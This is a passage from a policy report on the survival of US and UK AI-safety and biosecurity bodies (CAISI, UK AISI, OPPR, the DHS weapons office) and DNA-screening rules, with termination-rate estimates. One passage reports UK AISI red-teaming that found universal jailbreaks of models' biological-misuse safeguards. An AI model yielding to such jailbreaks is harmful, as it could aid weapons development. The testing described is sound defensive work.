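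The bill has supporters in both parties and in the White House. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger amount. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The center would then be under divided government, which was associated with fewer terminations in the studies of agencies but more in the study of programs.

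A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors of AI models. Transformer gave the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, because it would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats accept.

### A second new name and the Super Intelligence Force

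On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The order changes no statute, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. CAISI soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In late November, its web page still listed its June 2025 tasks almost word for word, including the sentence on biosecurity and chemical weapons, with the new term replacing the old.

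On October 4 Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as an interagency group that will report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its subjects include biosecurity and whether AI companies should have to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force brings senior officials together to make recommendations, while CAISI tests models, so the Force does not obviously make the center redundant.

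CAISI remained part of NIST in November, but the White House had been gaining influence over it. On October 12 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move there and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both to help manage the center, according to the same report. The Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, later described a looser arrangement in which the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally.

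Cairncross lost his job in November. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Clayton is now also the acting national cyber director. If Cairncross's role in managing CAISI belonged to his office, Clayton, who chairs the Force, has inherited it, at least until the Senate confirms a successor. This is the clearest connection between the Force and CAISI so far, and it arose from a change of personnel.

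Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer contact with the White House could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. Lewis's results also suggest a longer-term risk, because longer-lived agencies tended to have protections from presidential control and CAISI has none. If it becomes closely associated with one president's advisers, the next president may have more reason to replace it.

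### Four names for the British institute

The British institute began earlier, as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. (A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses.) The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

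The last of these changes also narrowed the organisation's work. The institute took over the taskforce's research on the risks of advanced models. Other parts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took over the taskforce's work on finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's AI industry. The institute also stayed in that department, with no law establishing it.

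After Labour won the general election of July 2024, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, kept the institute. It is not an executive agency, but as a prominent creation of the defeated prime minister it had seemed likely to face the risk that James and colleagues found when ministers change. In November 2024 Kyle said that the government would make it an independent body by law, but ministers had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025.

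In February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile completely with the rest of the announcement.

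UK AISI is much larger than CAISI, with more than three times as many staff. It has put its funding at about £66 million a year, which is close to $90 million. Transformer says this is almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press says it is eight times as much. The estimates differ mostly because Transformer includes CAISI's loan, which brings CAISI's total to $15 million rather than $10 million.

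Work on chemical and biological risks remained a large part of the UK institute's research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described a study in which people without expert training tried to write a plan for recreating a virus from its genetic material. Those with access to AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan as those with only the internet. A feasible plan is still far from a weapon, because carrying it out takes laboratory skill and materials.

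The institute also tests the safeguards that are supposed to stop models from helping with such work. Its staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question on a subject. Experts needed about ten minutes to find one for questions about biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later. This is evidence of better safeguards, but it comes from only two models, and the experts got past the safeguards in both.

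In 2026 AI companies were still publishing some of UK AISI's results. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, because its agreements with companies allow it to share results confidentially. Still, it suggests that UK AISI has more visible influence on American models than CAISI does.

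UK AISI has no power to regulate companies either, but it is better connected within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Advisers close to the American president seem to have decided what to do about Mythos mostly without CAISI.

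### Continuity or loss of mission

People disagreed about the American renaming from the start. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). His organization was asking Congress to fund the center, so it had a reason to stress what the two parties agreed on. A month later, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward innovation, speed and global competition.

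Both were predicting what the center would do, and the record since then supports Carson on the testing of dangerous capabilities. The chemistry project continued, and CAISI kept testing models before release and still had an agreement to share research with the British institute. Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026.

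Carvao was right about the center's stated priorities. NIST's March 2026 presentation listed five areas of focus for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, the secure use of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. An office that promotes a product has less reason to publicize the product's dangers. Some members of Congress have the same worry about the entire Commerce Department, whose job is to help the economy grow.

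The halt on publishing also reduces public accountability, but it is weak evidence about the renaming. It came a year later, after the release of models with much stronger cyber capabilities, when officials may have had security reasons to keep some findings secret. CAISI had published evaluations for eleven months after the renaming, including one of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026.

The case for continuity is stronger in Britain. In July 2025, five months after losing "safety" from its name, UK AISI launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. This strongly suggests that it had not given up on long-term risks. The main loss was the study of bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organization that researches AI's effects on society, criticized the government for excluding it, and UK AISI's later work on weapons and alignment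 does not address that criticism.

The mission therefore survived only in part. Both countries still have a government office that tests whether AI can help make a biological weapon, but people concerned mainly about discrimination by AI systems lost the support of both offices.

### How the studies would classify the two institutes

Both institutes count as surviving under Lewis's rule because neither has changed location. The American institute has been renamed twice and its list of tasks has changed, but it is still in NIST. The British institute has had several names and is still in the same department. Moving three officials to the White House would not change the American institute's status, because the institute would stay in NIST.

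Berry and colleagues would not count a renaming as a mutation either, but they would count a split or a transfer. The best candidate is the British change of November 2023, which looks like a split because the taskforce's research went to the new institute and its other jobs went elsewhere in the department. The 2025 renaming does not look like a split. In the US, the June 2026 order gave other agencies a large role in testing cyber capabilities, but CAISI kept its own evaluations, so the order looks more like a new parallel program than a transfer.

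The table adds three other rules. Greasley and Hanretty's rule counts a change of name as termination, so both institutes would count as terminated under it, although neither belongs in their sample.

| Rule | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman: does the boundary around the staff remain? | Survived | Survived |
| Lewis: have name, location and functions all changed? | Survived | Survived |
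| Berry and colleagues: has the activity ended, merged, split or moved? | No change | Probably mutated in 2023, no change since |
| Kuipers and colleagues: how many transitions? | Two | Three |
| Greasley and Hanretty: does a new name count? | Terminated twice | Terminated three times |

Lewis's data might not have included either institute. CAISI is a unit of NIST with about half of one percent of NIST's budget, so it may be too small for the directory he used. A British version of his data would probably also leave out UK AISI, because it is one part of a department. Lewis excluded research institutions too, but that rule is less certain to apply to the institutes, because he kept the Office of Technology Assessment, which did similar advisory work.

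Berry and colleagues would also have had trouble including CAISI, because their catalog covers only help to outside recipients and CAISI mostly does its own testing. The catalog could conceivably have an entry for CAISI's help to AI companies, but it would describe only part of the center's work.

The bills before Congress would also make CAISI harder to classify. If Obernolte's bill passes, CAISI will have a statute, but Lewis would still classify it, like USAID, as founded by executive action. The Great American AI Act would give the center ten times its present appropriation, a new place in the Commerce Department and the power to license auditors. If Congress also renamed it, the center would count as terminated under Lewis's rule, even though it would be more powerful than before.

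## US offices for biological threats

CAISI's tests are a small part of what the US government does about biological risk. Other offices coordinate the response to outbreaks, assess the threat from biological weapons and advise on dangerous research. A federal rule also restricts where scientists can buy synthetic DNA. In 2025 and 2026, one of these offices went without staff for about a year, Congress agreed to break up another, and the White House replaced the rule.

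### The White House pandemic office

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in December 2022. The office opened in mid-2023 and took over the duties of the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox (AABB, 2023). Its first director, retired major general Paul Friedrichs, started on August 7. Much of its work was coordinating agencies during an outbreak and writing a playbook for the next one.

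OPPR had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Time reported 18 in January 2025, perhaps because its count included people on loan from other agencies, and said more than half were leaving before the inauguration. The White House removed the office's web pages, and a former official told KVIA that OPPR existed "in name only". Think Global Health reported that the last of the staff had left by the end of June 2025.

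Accounts differ on whether the office had a director in those months. NOTUS writes that the administration appointed Gerald Parker to lead it and that he resigned. Think Global Health says that several outlets wrongly reported this appointment in February 2025, and that Parker was senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response at the National Security Council (NSC) until he resigned in July. The second account is more convincing because it names his specific post at the NSC and explains how the confusion arose.

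For about a year, OPPR existed in law but had no staff, which is as clear a case of de facto termination as USAID. Think Global Health argued that the administration was breaking its legal obligation to maintain the office. But a lawsuit like the one that restored AmeriCorps would have been harder to bring. In that case, states could show a judge the grants they had lost, whereas OPPR coordinated other agencies and did not fund services that anyone outside the government would immediately miss.

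In early July 2026, the administration put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, in charge of OPPR without a court ordering it to. Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo at the time, and the United States had a record measles outbreak. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Brenner as the office's director. She is on loan from the health department and was the office's only health official when NOTUS reported on it. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". The White House said that the NSC and two other councils were handling pandemic preparedness together, and that Brenner was there to help with the current outbreaks.

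Because the law was still in force, the president could reopen the office without asking Congress. A researcher who checked only in January 2025 and August 2026 would find the same office under the same law and record no termination. The year without staff would appear only in yearly or monthly employment records.

OPPR fits Lewis's finding on complete switches of party control, since Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress when the office was created and Republicans held all three when it was left without staff. But the law creating it had bipartisan support, and Trump had already disbanded a similar White House unit in 2018. His own view of such offices may explain the loss of staff better than the change of party does.

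The office's part in AI-related risk was indirect. Former officials told NOTUS that under Biden it helped finish policies on biological threats. The 2026 research and DNA policies, which both deal with AI, assign that work to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and NIST. The White House's description of Brenner's job also suggests that AI is not a priority for the reopened office.

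### The office for weapons of mass destruction

The Department of Homeland Security set up its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office in December 2017, before any law required one. Crews (2017), in *DHS Forms Office to Coordinate Efforts Against Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reported that it would combine the department's main functions for countering these weapons under James McDonnell, who already ran its nuclear detection office. Congress wrote the office into law in 2018 and made it the department's lead organization for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, according to the summary of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* (2026).

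This office had a direct role in AI policy. Biden's 2023 AI order required the department to study how AI could be misused to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the office reported on the subject in 2024. The office needed a new authorization from Congress in 2023, but Senator Rand Paul held up the bill with procedural objections, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. It kept operating, with just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, until DOGE became interested in closing it.

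The administration asked Congress for permission to dismantle the office, which it had not done for most of the closures of 2025. Since 2007, annual spending laws had barred the department from using its general power to reorganize itself unless Congress explicitly agreed. The president's 2026 budget proposed an exception that would let him dismantle the office completely and move its functions elsewhere in the department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026), Congress accepted the exception, and the office no longer has its own line in the spending law.

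About three weeks after the negotiators' agreement on the transfers appeared, Representative Andy Ogles introduced the U.S. Congress' *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would have extended the office's authorization until the end of February 2027, according to Congress.wiki's *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026), but it did not advance. fedbudgetguy's *Homeland Security Appropriations* records that the spending bill passed the House on April 30, 2026 and became law.

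The explanatory statement published with the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* divides the office's functions and money, about $375 million in total, among seven parts of the department.

| Part of the department | 2026 funds, $ million | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 216.7 | 58% |
| Office of the Secretary | 57.2 | 15% |
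| Science and Technology Directorate | 54.4 | 14% |
| Customs and Border Protection | 42.1 | 11% |
| Coast Guard, Transportation Security Administration and Secret Service | 4.6 | 1% |

Congress clearly wanted this work to continue after the reorganization. It told the homeland security secretary to appoint a coordinator for the whole department and to report within 90 days on how the department would avoid any "degradation of the functions". In September 2026 the leaders of the Science and Technology Directorate were promising large investments and new positions in biosurveillance, the monitoring of biological threats. According to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026), they now treat it as one of their three main subjects, and the department has asked companies how AI could help. Biosurveillance, one of the office's fields, may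 therefore get more attention than it did before the office closed, although so far these are mostly plans.

The closure removes the organization that held the functions together. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026), a specialist on chemical security, thinks moving training to FEMA makes sense because FEMA already runs much of the department's training. But an assistant secretary used to speak for the whole subject, and a career-level coordinator will have less influence. Lewis made the same argument about structure in general. It is hard to test here until the department faces a decision on which the old office would have disagreed with the agencies that absorbed it.

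The AI work, for example, could be dropped. Congress moved the assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks to the department's policy office, so that office would be the most natural one to update the 2024 report. But the instructions on the transfers do not assign the update to anyone, and it is unclear who is responsible for a report written under a revoked order once the office that wrote it is gone.

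The law that describes the office, with an assistant secretary at its head, was still in force in May 2026, and Coyle argued that Congress should rewrite it. An August 30 budget record from OMB (2026) still covers older money under the office's name, but such an account can stay open long after the staff have moved. The office is gone by Kaufman's test, because its staff no longer share an organizational boundary, and Lewis would probably count it as terminated too. Carpenter and Lewis, who looked for legal termination, would have to decide whether a spending law that permits an office to be dismantled amounts to abolishing it.

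The office began in Trump's first term and ended in his second, both times while Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so political turnover does not explain its closure. The closure fits better with Lewis's other result, that unified government raises the risk of termination even for agencies founded by the party in power.

### The science board

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity has the weakest legal footing of the three bodies. A 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism, by a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed a standing board of experts to advise the government on research that could be misused. The health secretary created the board by charter that year. The secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) provides the staff. A 2006 law gives the board some tasks concerning high-security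 laboratories but did not create it.

Advisory committees like the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity generally expire after two years unless the government renews their charter. An administration that wants to get rid of one can let the charter lapse, or keep the charter and call no meetings. An earlier gap in the board's meetings had lasted well over a year when NIH replaced eleven of its members in July 2014. The board met again that October and later wrote the recommendations behind the 2024 federal policy on dangerous pathogen research.

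It is uncertain whether the board is active, in another long pause, or quietly terminated. Determining this would require a current charter, to show that it still exists in law, and lists of members and meetings since January 2025, to show whether it is working. Lewis avoided this problem by leaving advisory commissions out of his data. O'Leary's British results suggest that a government closes such commissions first when it wants to announce closures.

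Its old subject is still a matter of federal policy. On July 20, 2026, OSTP approved a replacement for the 2024 policy, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has campaigned against such research, notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the new policy bans seven categories of experiment, most of which appeared in the Fink report. He also reports that OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. The policy gives this monitoring to officials, although an advisory board of outside scientists could have done some of it.

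The policy applies to AI when someone plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from computer modeling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). It still allows purely computational work, including software that could design new organisms, unless the work involves a foreign country or organization that the government regards as a concern.

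### A rule that outlived its order

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to specification, or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Screening an order means comparing its sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Several screening policies have replaced one another since 2010, so readers can trace the history of a rule separately from that of any office.

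The first federal guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders, issued in 2010, was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the industry turned it into its own standards and that the government issued revised voluntary guidance in 2023. Biden's AI order later that year called for firmer measures. Under that order, OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on April 29, 2024, and presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI. Recipients of federal funding for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework.

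Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, but the screening framework remained in place. Its requirements for buyers were due to take effect on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. On May 5, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It put a moratorium on experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful to people and required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

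It was unclear which rules were in force after that. The official page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still showed the old text, with a note that it would be updated once a new version was available. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* treats the order as having cancelled the funding requirement. Yet on October 2, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) was still warning suppliers about a step in the framework due on October 13. From that date, they were supposed to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble an entry on a government list. The guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

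According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would fail to detect. Tools that search for resemblance to known pathogens are most likely to miss a sequence that does the same harm but looks different.

The replacement came on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. An unnamed former official blamed the delay on turnover among the NSC and OSTP staff working on these policies. That is one person's opinion, but it is plausible that emptying the offices that coordinate policy slowed the writing. The table shows how the rule and the duty fared through these changes.

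| Date | Presidential order behind the rule | Written rule | Duty on federally funded buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Biden's AI order | Framework published | Not yet started |
| January 2025 | Revoked | Framework remains | Not yet started |
| April 26, 2025 | None | Framework remains | Due to start |
| May 5, 2025 | Trump's order on biological research | Framework awaiting replacement | In doubt |
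| November 5, 2026 | Same | New national policy | Starts in phases |
| October 2027 | Same | Same | Due to be in full force |

The original order, the rule and the duty therefore ended at different times. OSTP, which wrote the framework, stayed open throughout and issued the policy on dangerous research that the May 2025 order had also required. Berry and colleagues would count the change to the screening requirement as a mutation, but that classification does not show the eighteen-month gap in which a laboratory could not easily tell whether it had a duty.

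The new policy is stricter than the old one. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a NIST-verified tool, check who the customer is, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified tool has not approved. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a violation can cost a researcher all federal funding for up to five years and count against the researcher's whole institution.

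Under the new US rules on synthetic DNA, NIST is supposed to test suppliers, which used to vouch for themselves. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, instead describes a change from voluntary to binding rules. That is only partly right and is the smaller difference, because the 2024 framework was already a condition of funding.

Experts quoted in the same article welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that a malicious buyer could split an order among suppliers to stay below the length limit, and that the policy covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back. The policy also places no specific duties on developers of AI models and biological design tools, and instead makes suppliers and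 their customers responsible.

The policy could also fail without anyone repealing it if, like the offices, it loses the people needed to carry it out. NIST has 340 days to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the suppliers, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the funding is certain. If NIST can't verify the tools in time, laboratories will have nobody to buy from under the new rule, which would probably lead to a delay or a waiver.

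NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, therefore wants Congress to turn the policy into a law that covers every supplier, including those with no federally funded customers. This has more support than most regulation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds that both parties treat screening as a matter of national security and that the industry is asking for binding rules, partly because firms that screen now compete with others that don't pay for it. Some AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress for the same thing. The two bills on the subject, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, have sponsors from both parties but will expire with the current Congress, and NTI is already aiming for a combined version in the next one.

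## What survival odds the studies imply for AI and biosecurity bodies

The older studies allow a rough estimate of the yearly risk that an AI institute or biosecurity office will be terminated, once their results are converted to a common scale.

### The studies on one scale

The table shows the number of terminations in each study divided by its body-years, where one body-year is one agency or program existing for one year. The last column shows how long it would take for half of a group to be terminated if the average rate applied every year.

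| Bodies | Terminations | Body-years | Rate per year | Years until half have ended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| US departmental organizations that existed in 1923 | 27 | about 8,100 | 0.3% | 207 |
| Federal domestic programs, deaths only | 197 | 19,169 | 1.0% | 67 |
| Independent US agencies, 1933–2011 | 74 | about 4,900 | 1.5% | 46 |
| New Deal organizations | 47 | 1,854 | 2.5% | 27 |
| US agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | 251 | 6,477 | 3.9% | 18 |
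| Federal domestic programs, deaths and mutations | 1,253 | 19,169 | 6.5% | 10 |
| British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | 420 | 5,713 | 7.4% | 9 |

Kaufman compared two lists of organizations rather than following them year by year, so the first row assumes that the 27 endings came at even intervals. The row for the postwar agencies uses the 6,477 yearly records in Lewis's models instead of all 6,550, which raises the rate from 3.8% to 3.9%. The combined rate for program deaths and mutations is higher than the 4–5% that Berry and colleagues give for a program's first ten years, perhaps because some programs mutated more than once.

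The last column is only a guide because it treats each average as constant. It implies that half of the New Deal organizations would last 27 years, but more than half had ended by age twelve.

### Why the rates differ so much

The highest rate in the table is 22 times the lowest, partly because definitions of termination differ. The two program rows cover the same programs in the same years, but counting mutations as well as deaths makes the rate more than six times as high.

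*Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* (Glor, 2013), which compares 33 studies of how often organizations end, includes a similar example from outside government. In a study of US trade associations over 83 years, 10.6% had disbanded. The share roughly triples, to 32.7%, if associations that merged, changed into something else or vanished from the records also count.

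The estimated termination rate also depends on which organizations are sampled. The New Deal organizations ended at about 6.3% a year until age twelve and about 1% a year after that. A researcher who started with those still open at age twelve would have found a rate of about 1% instead of 2.5%. Kaufman similarly started with organizations that had already lasted until 1923.

Lewis's rate is almost twelve times Kaufman's. Differences in sampling and definitions could produce a gap that large even if the agencies in both studies faced the same underlying risk. Sampling changes the rate by a factor of 2.5 in the New Deal data, and definitions change it by a factor of three in one example and six in the other. Multiplying the sampling factor by each definition factor gives a gap of between eight and sixteen times. These factors come from other groups of organizations, so they don't prove that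 the underlying risk was the same.

Converting results to a common scale can also introduce errors. Glor expected private firms to have the highest death rate, but found that the US federal government did. She calculated yearly rates by dividing the share of organizations that died by the number of years, the same shortcut that Kuipers and colleagues used. Excluding two unusual groups, her private-sector rates are below 1% a year, while Hamilton and colleagues found nearly 7% for listed companies. Her ranking may therefore be due more to her method than to real differences between governments and businesses.

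### Agencies and programs

The termination rate also depends on whether a study counts agencies or programs. The agencies in Lewis's study ended about four times as often as the programs in Berry and colleagues' study. This fits the view that government functions outlast the organizations that perform them.

The comparison doesn't prove that programs last longer than agencies. Lewis counted many reorganizations as terminations, so his 3.9% rate for agencies falls between the rate at which programs died and the higher rate at which they either mutated or died. His agencies also include defense and foreign affairs bodies and go back to 1946, while the programs are all domestic and start in 1971. And not all programs are durable: Glor notes that federal credit programs had a high death rate, although she warns against drawing conclusions about programs from it.

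A better test would take the agencies that Congress or a president closed and follow each of their programs for a decade. Without such a test, the fourfold difference is only suggestive.

### An estimate for a body without a statute

A department set up CAISI without a law under one party's president, and from January 2025 the other party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

To apply Lewis's hazard ratios, we first need the termination rate, *r*, for a non-statutory agency whose founding party holds the presidency under divided government. We can't use the 3.9% average for this because it already includes many agencies under hostile presidents and unified government.

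In Lewis's data, 46% of the yearly records come from years with a president of the other party. He gives no shares for the other two conditions, so both are assumptions here. One party held the presidency and Congress in 21 of the 52 years, but mostly in the earlier decades, when fewer of these agencies existed, so a reasonable guess is that a third of the records come from such years. For creation by statute, the estimate uses an assumed share of half.

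The hazard ratios are 1.68 for a president of the other party, 1.95 for unified government and 0.48 for creation by statute:

3.88% = r × (0.54 + 0.46 × 1.68) × (0.67 + 0.33 × 1.95) × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.48)

3.88% = r × 1.28, so r ≈ 3.0%

With a hostile president and unified government, the rate is:

3.0% × 1.68 × 1.95 ≈ 10% a year

The chance of termination over four years is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about a third. The next table repeats the calculation for a statutory body and for divided government. In every row the president is from the other party.

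| Type of body and government | Yearly risk | Over two years | Over four years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No statute, unified government | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| Statute, unified government | 4.8% | 9% | 18% |
| No statute, divided government | 5.1% | 10% | 19% |
| Statute, divided government | 2.5% | 5% | 9% |

The calculation assumes that the three conditions occur independently in the data, so that, for example, agencies with statutes were as common under hostile presidents as under others. It also assumes that their effects multiply, so that a statute halves the risk whoever is in power. The four-year figures also assume that the risk stays the same each year.

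The guessed shares affect the result less than the uncertainty in Lewis's estimates does. The yearly risk in the first row would be about 9% if 30% of the records came from statutory agencies, and just under 12% if 70% did. With the presidential and unified-government ratios both at the bottom of their 95% intervals, the yearly risk is 7%, and with both at the top it is 13%.

Estimates may overstate how much a statute protects an agency. When Lewis reran his model as if the surviving agencies had lived for another 10 to 100 years, the effects of fixed features such as creation by statute shrank but remained significant. He also reports that Kaufman found no difference between statutory agencies and others. Kaufman had only 27 terminations, so he could easily have missed a difference, but the New Deal study found no clear benefit from a statute either.

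### After the elections of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The government will be divided from January 2027, so the third row of the table applies to CAISI until January 2029. Its estimated chance of termination over those two years is about 10%, compared with 19% without the election result.

The estimate for later years depends on which party controls the presidency and Congress after the next presidential election. If a Democrat wins and the party keeps Congress, the yearly risk of termination is about 6%, because unified government raises the risk even under a friendly president. If Republicans control both, the risk returns to 10%.

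Lewis counted Congress as hostile to an agency if control of the House had changed parties since the agency began. This rule makes no political sense for CAISI, which a Democratic administration created in November 2023, when Republicans held the House. The rule would count the Democratic House of 2027 as hostile to the office. Including this would raise the estimate from 5% to about 6%.

A more serious problem is that divided government may protect a non-statutory office far less than it protects other agencies. Lewis's ratio is an average over statutory and non-statutory agencies, but a commerce secretary can close CAISI without Congress. The new majority in Congress would have to protect the office indirectly, through hearings or conditions on the department's funding.

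Congress could hold hearings. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised oversight of AI companies and of the industry's ties to the White House. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Closing the government's main AI testing office would therefore attract a lot of attention.

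Passing a law is harder. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", but also that the two sides would probably make deals at some point. The House bill to put CAISI into law, which Roll Call covered in June, could be part of such a deal because it has Republican support. It is uncertain whether a later statute protects an office as well as one that created it, since Lewis measured only how agencies began.

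The White House pandemic office, OPPR, needs a separate estimate because party control switched completely in 2025 and 2026. If about 3% of Lewis's records involve such a switch, his second model gives a termination risk of roughly 8% a year for those years, even though the office was created by statute. From 2027, the much lower risk in the last row of the table applies. Neither figure covers the office's loss of staff in 2025, which was not a termination under Lewis's rule.

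### Where the estimate could go wrong

Lewis's data might not have included an office as small as CAISI. Small size could make the true risk of termination higher, as it seemed to among independent agencies, but a politician who wants to save money would gain little by closing a small office.

CAISI will be five years old in November 2028, the age at which the risk of termination peaks according to the abstract of Carpenter and Lewis. This hardly changes the estimate, because the risk varies so little with age.

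Their finding that deficits protect agencies can't be used to estimate the survival odds of AI and biosecurity bodies, because recent federal deficits are far larger than any in their data. Applied to deficits this large, it would imply that almost every agency is safe, which the closures of 2025 contradict.

AI policy is also too new for party labels to be a reliable guide. Lewis assumes that Republicans are more likely to close agencies that Democrats created, but the Trump administration kept the AI institute and asked Congress to nearly triple its budget. Although Lewis's coding rule classes such a president as hostile, the 3% rate for friendly presidents may be more accurate. But the parties have not settled their positions on AI, and a president's view of one company or adviser could change the institute's prospects within weeks.

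The record of the two AI institutes is too short to show how likely such bodies are to be terminated. They have existed for a combined total of about six and a half years, and neither has been terminated under Lewis's rule. If each had a 10% chance of termination per year, there would still be about a 50% chance of seeing no terminations in that time.

The estimate also leaves out refocusing, which both AI institutes have already been through. Lewis notes that his death rate would be higher if it included agencies whose missions had changed beyond recognition. For someone who wants independent public testing of AI models, a 10% risk of closure over two years may matter less than the chance that the office survives without doing such testing. A count of terminations would not include, for example, a decision to suppress the center's findings.

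These figures don't apply to UK AISI, because Lewis's hazard ratios describe a system with a separately elected president. The British rate of 7.4% a year would imply about a one-in-four chance of termination over four years, but that rate counts a renamed body as terminated.

### Can a government undo a precaution?

The belief that agencies hardly ever die supports an argument against acting early on AI or biological threats. According to this argument, waiting is the easier mistake to correct, because a government can still create an office later if the danger proves real, but it will be stuck with an office it didn't need.

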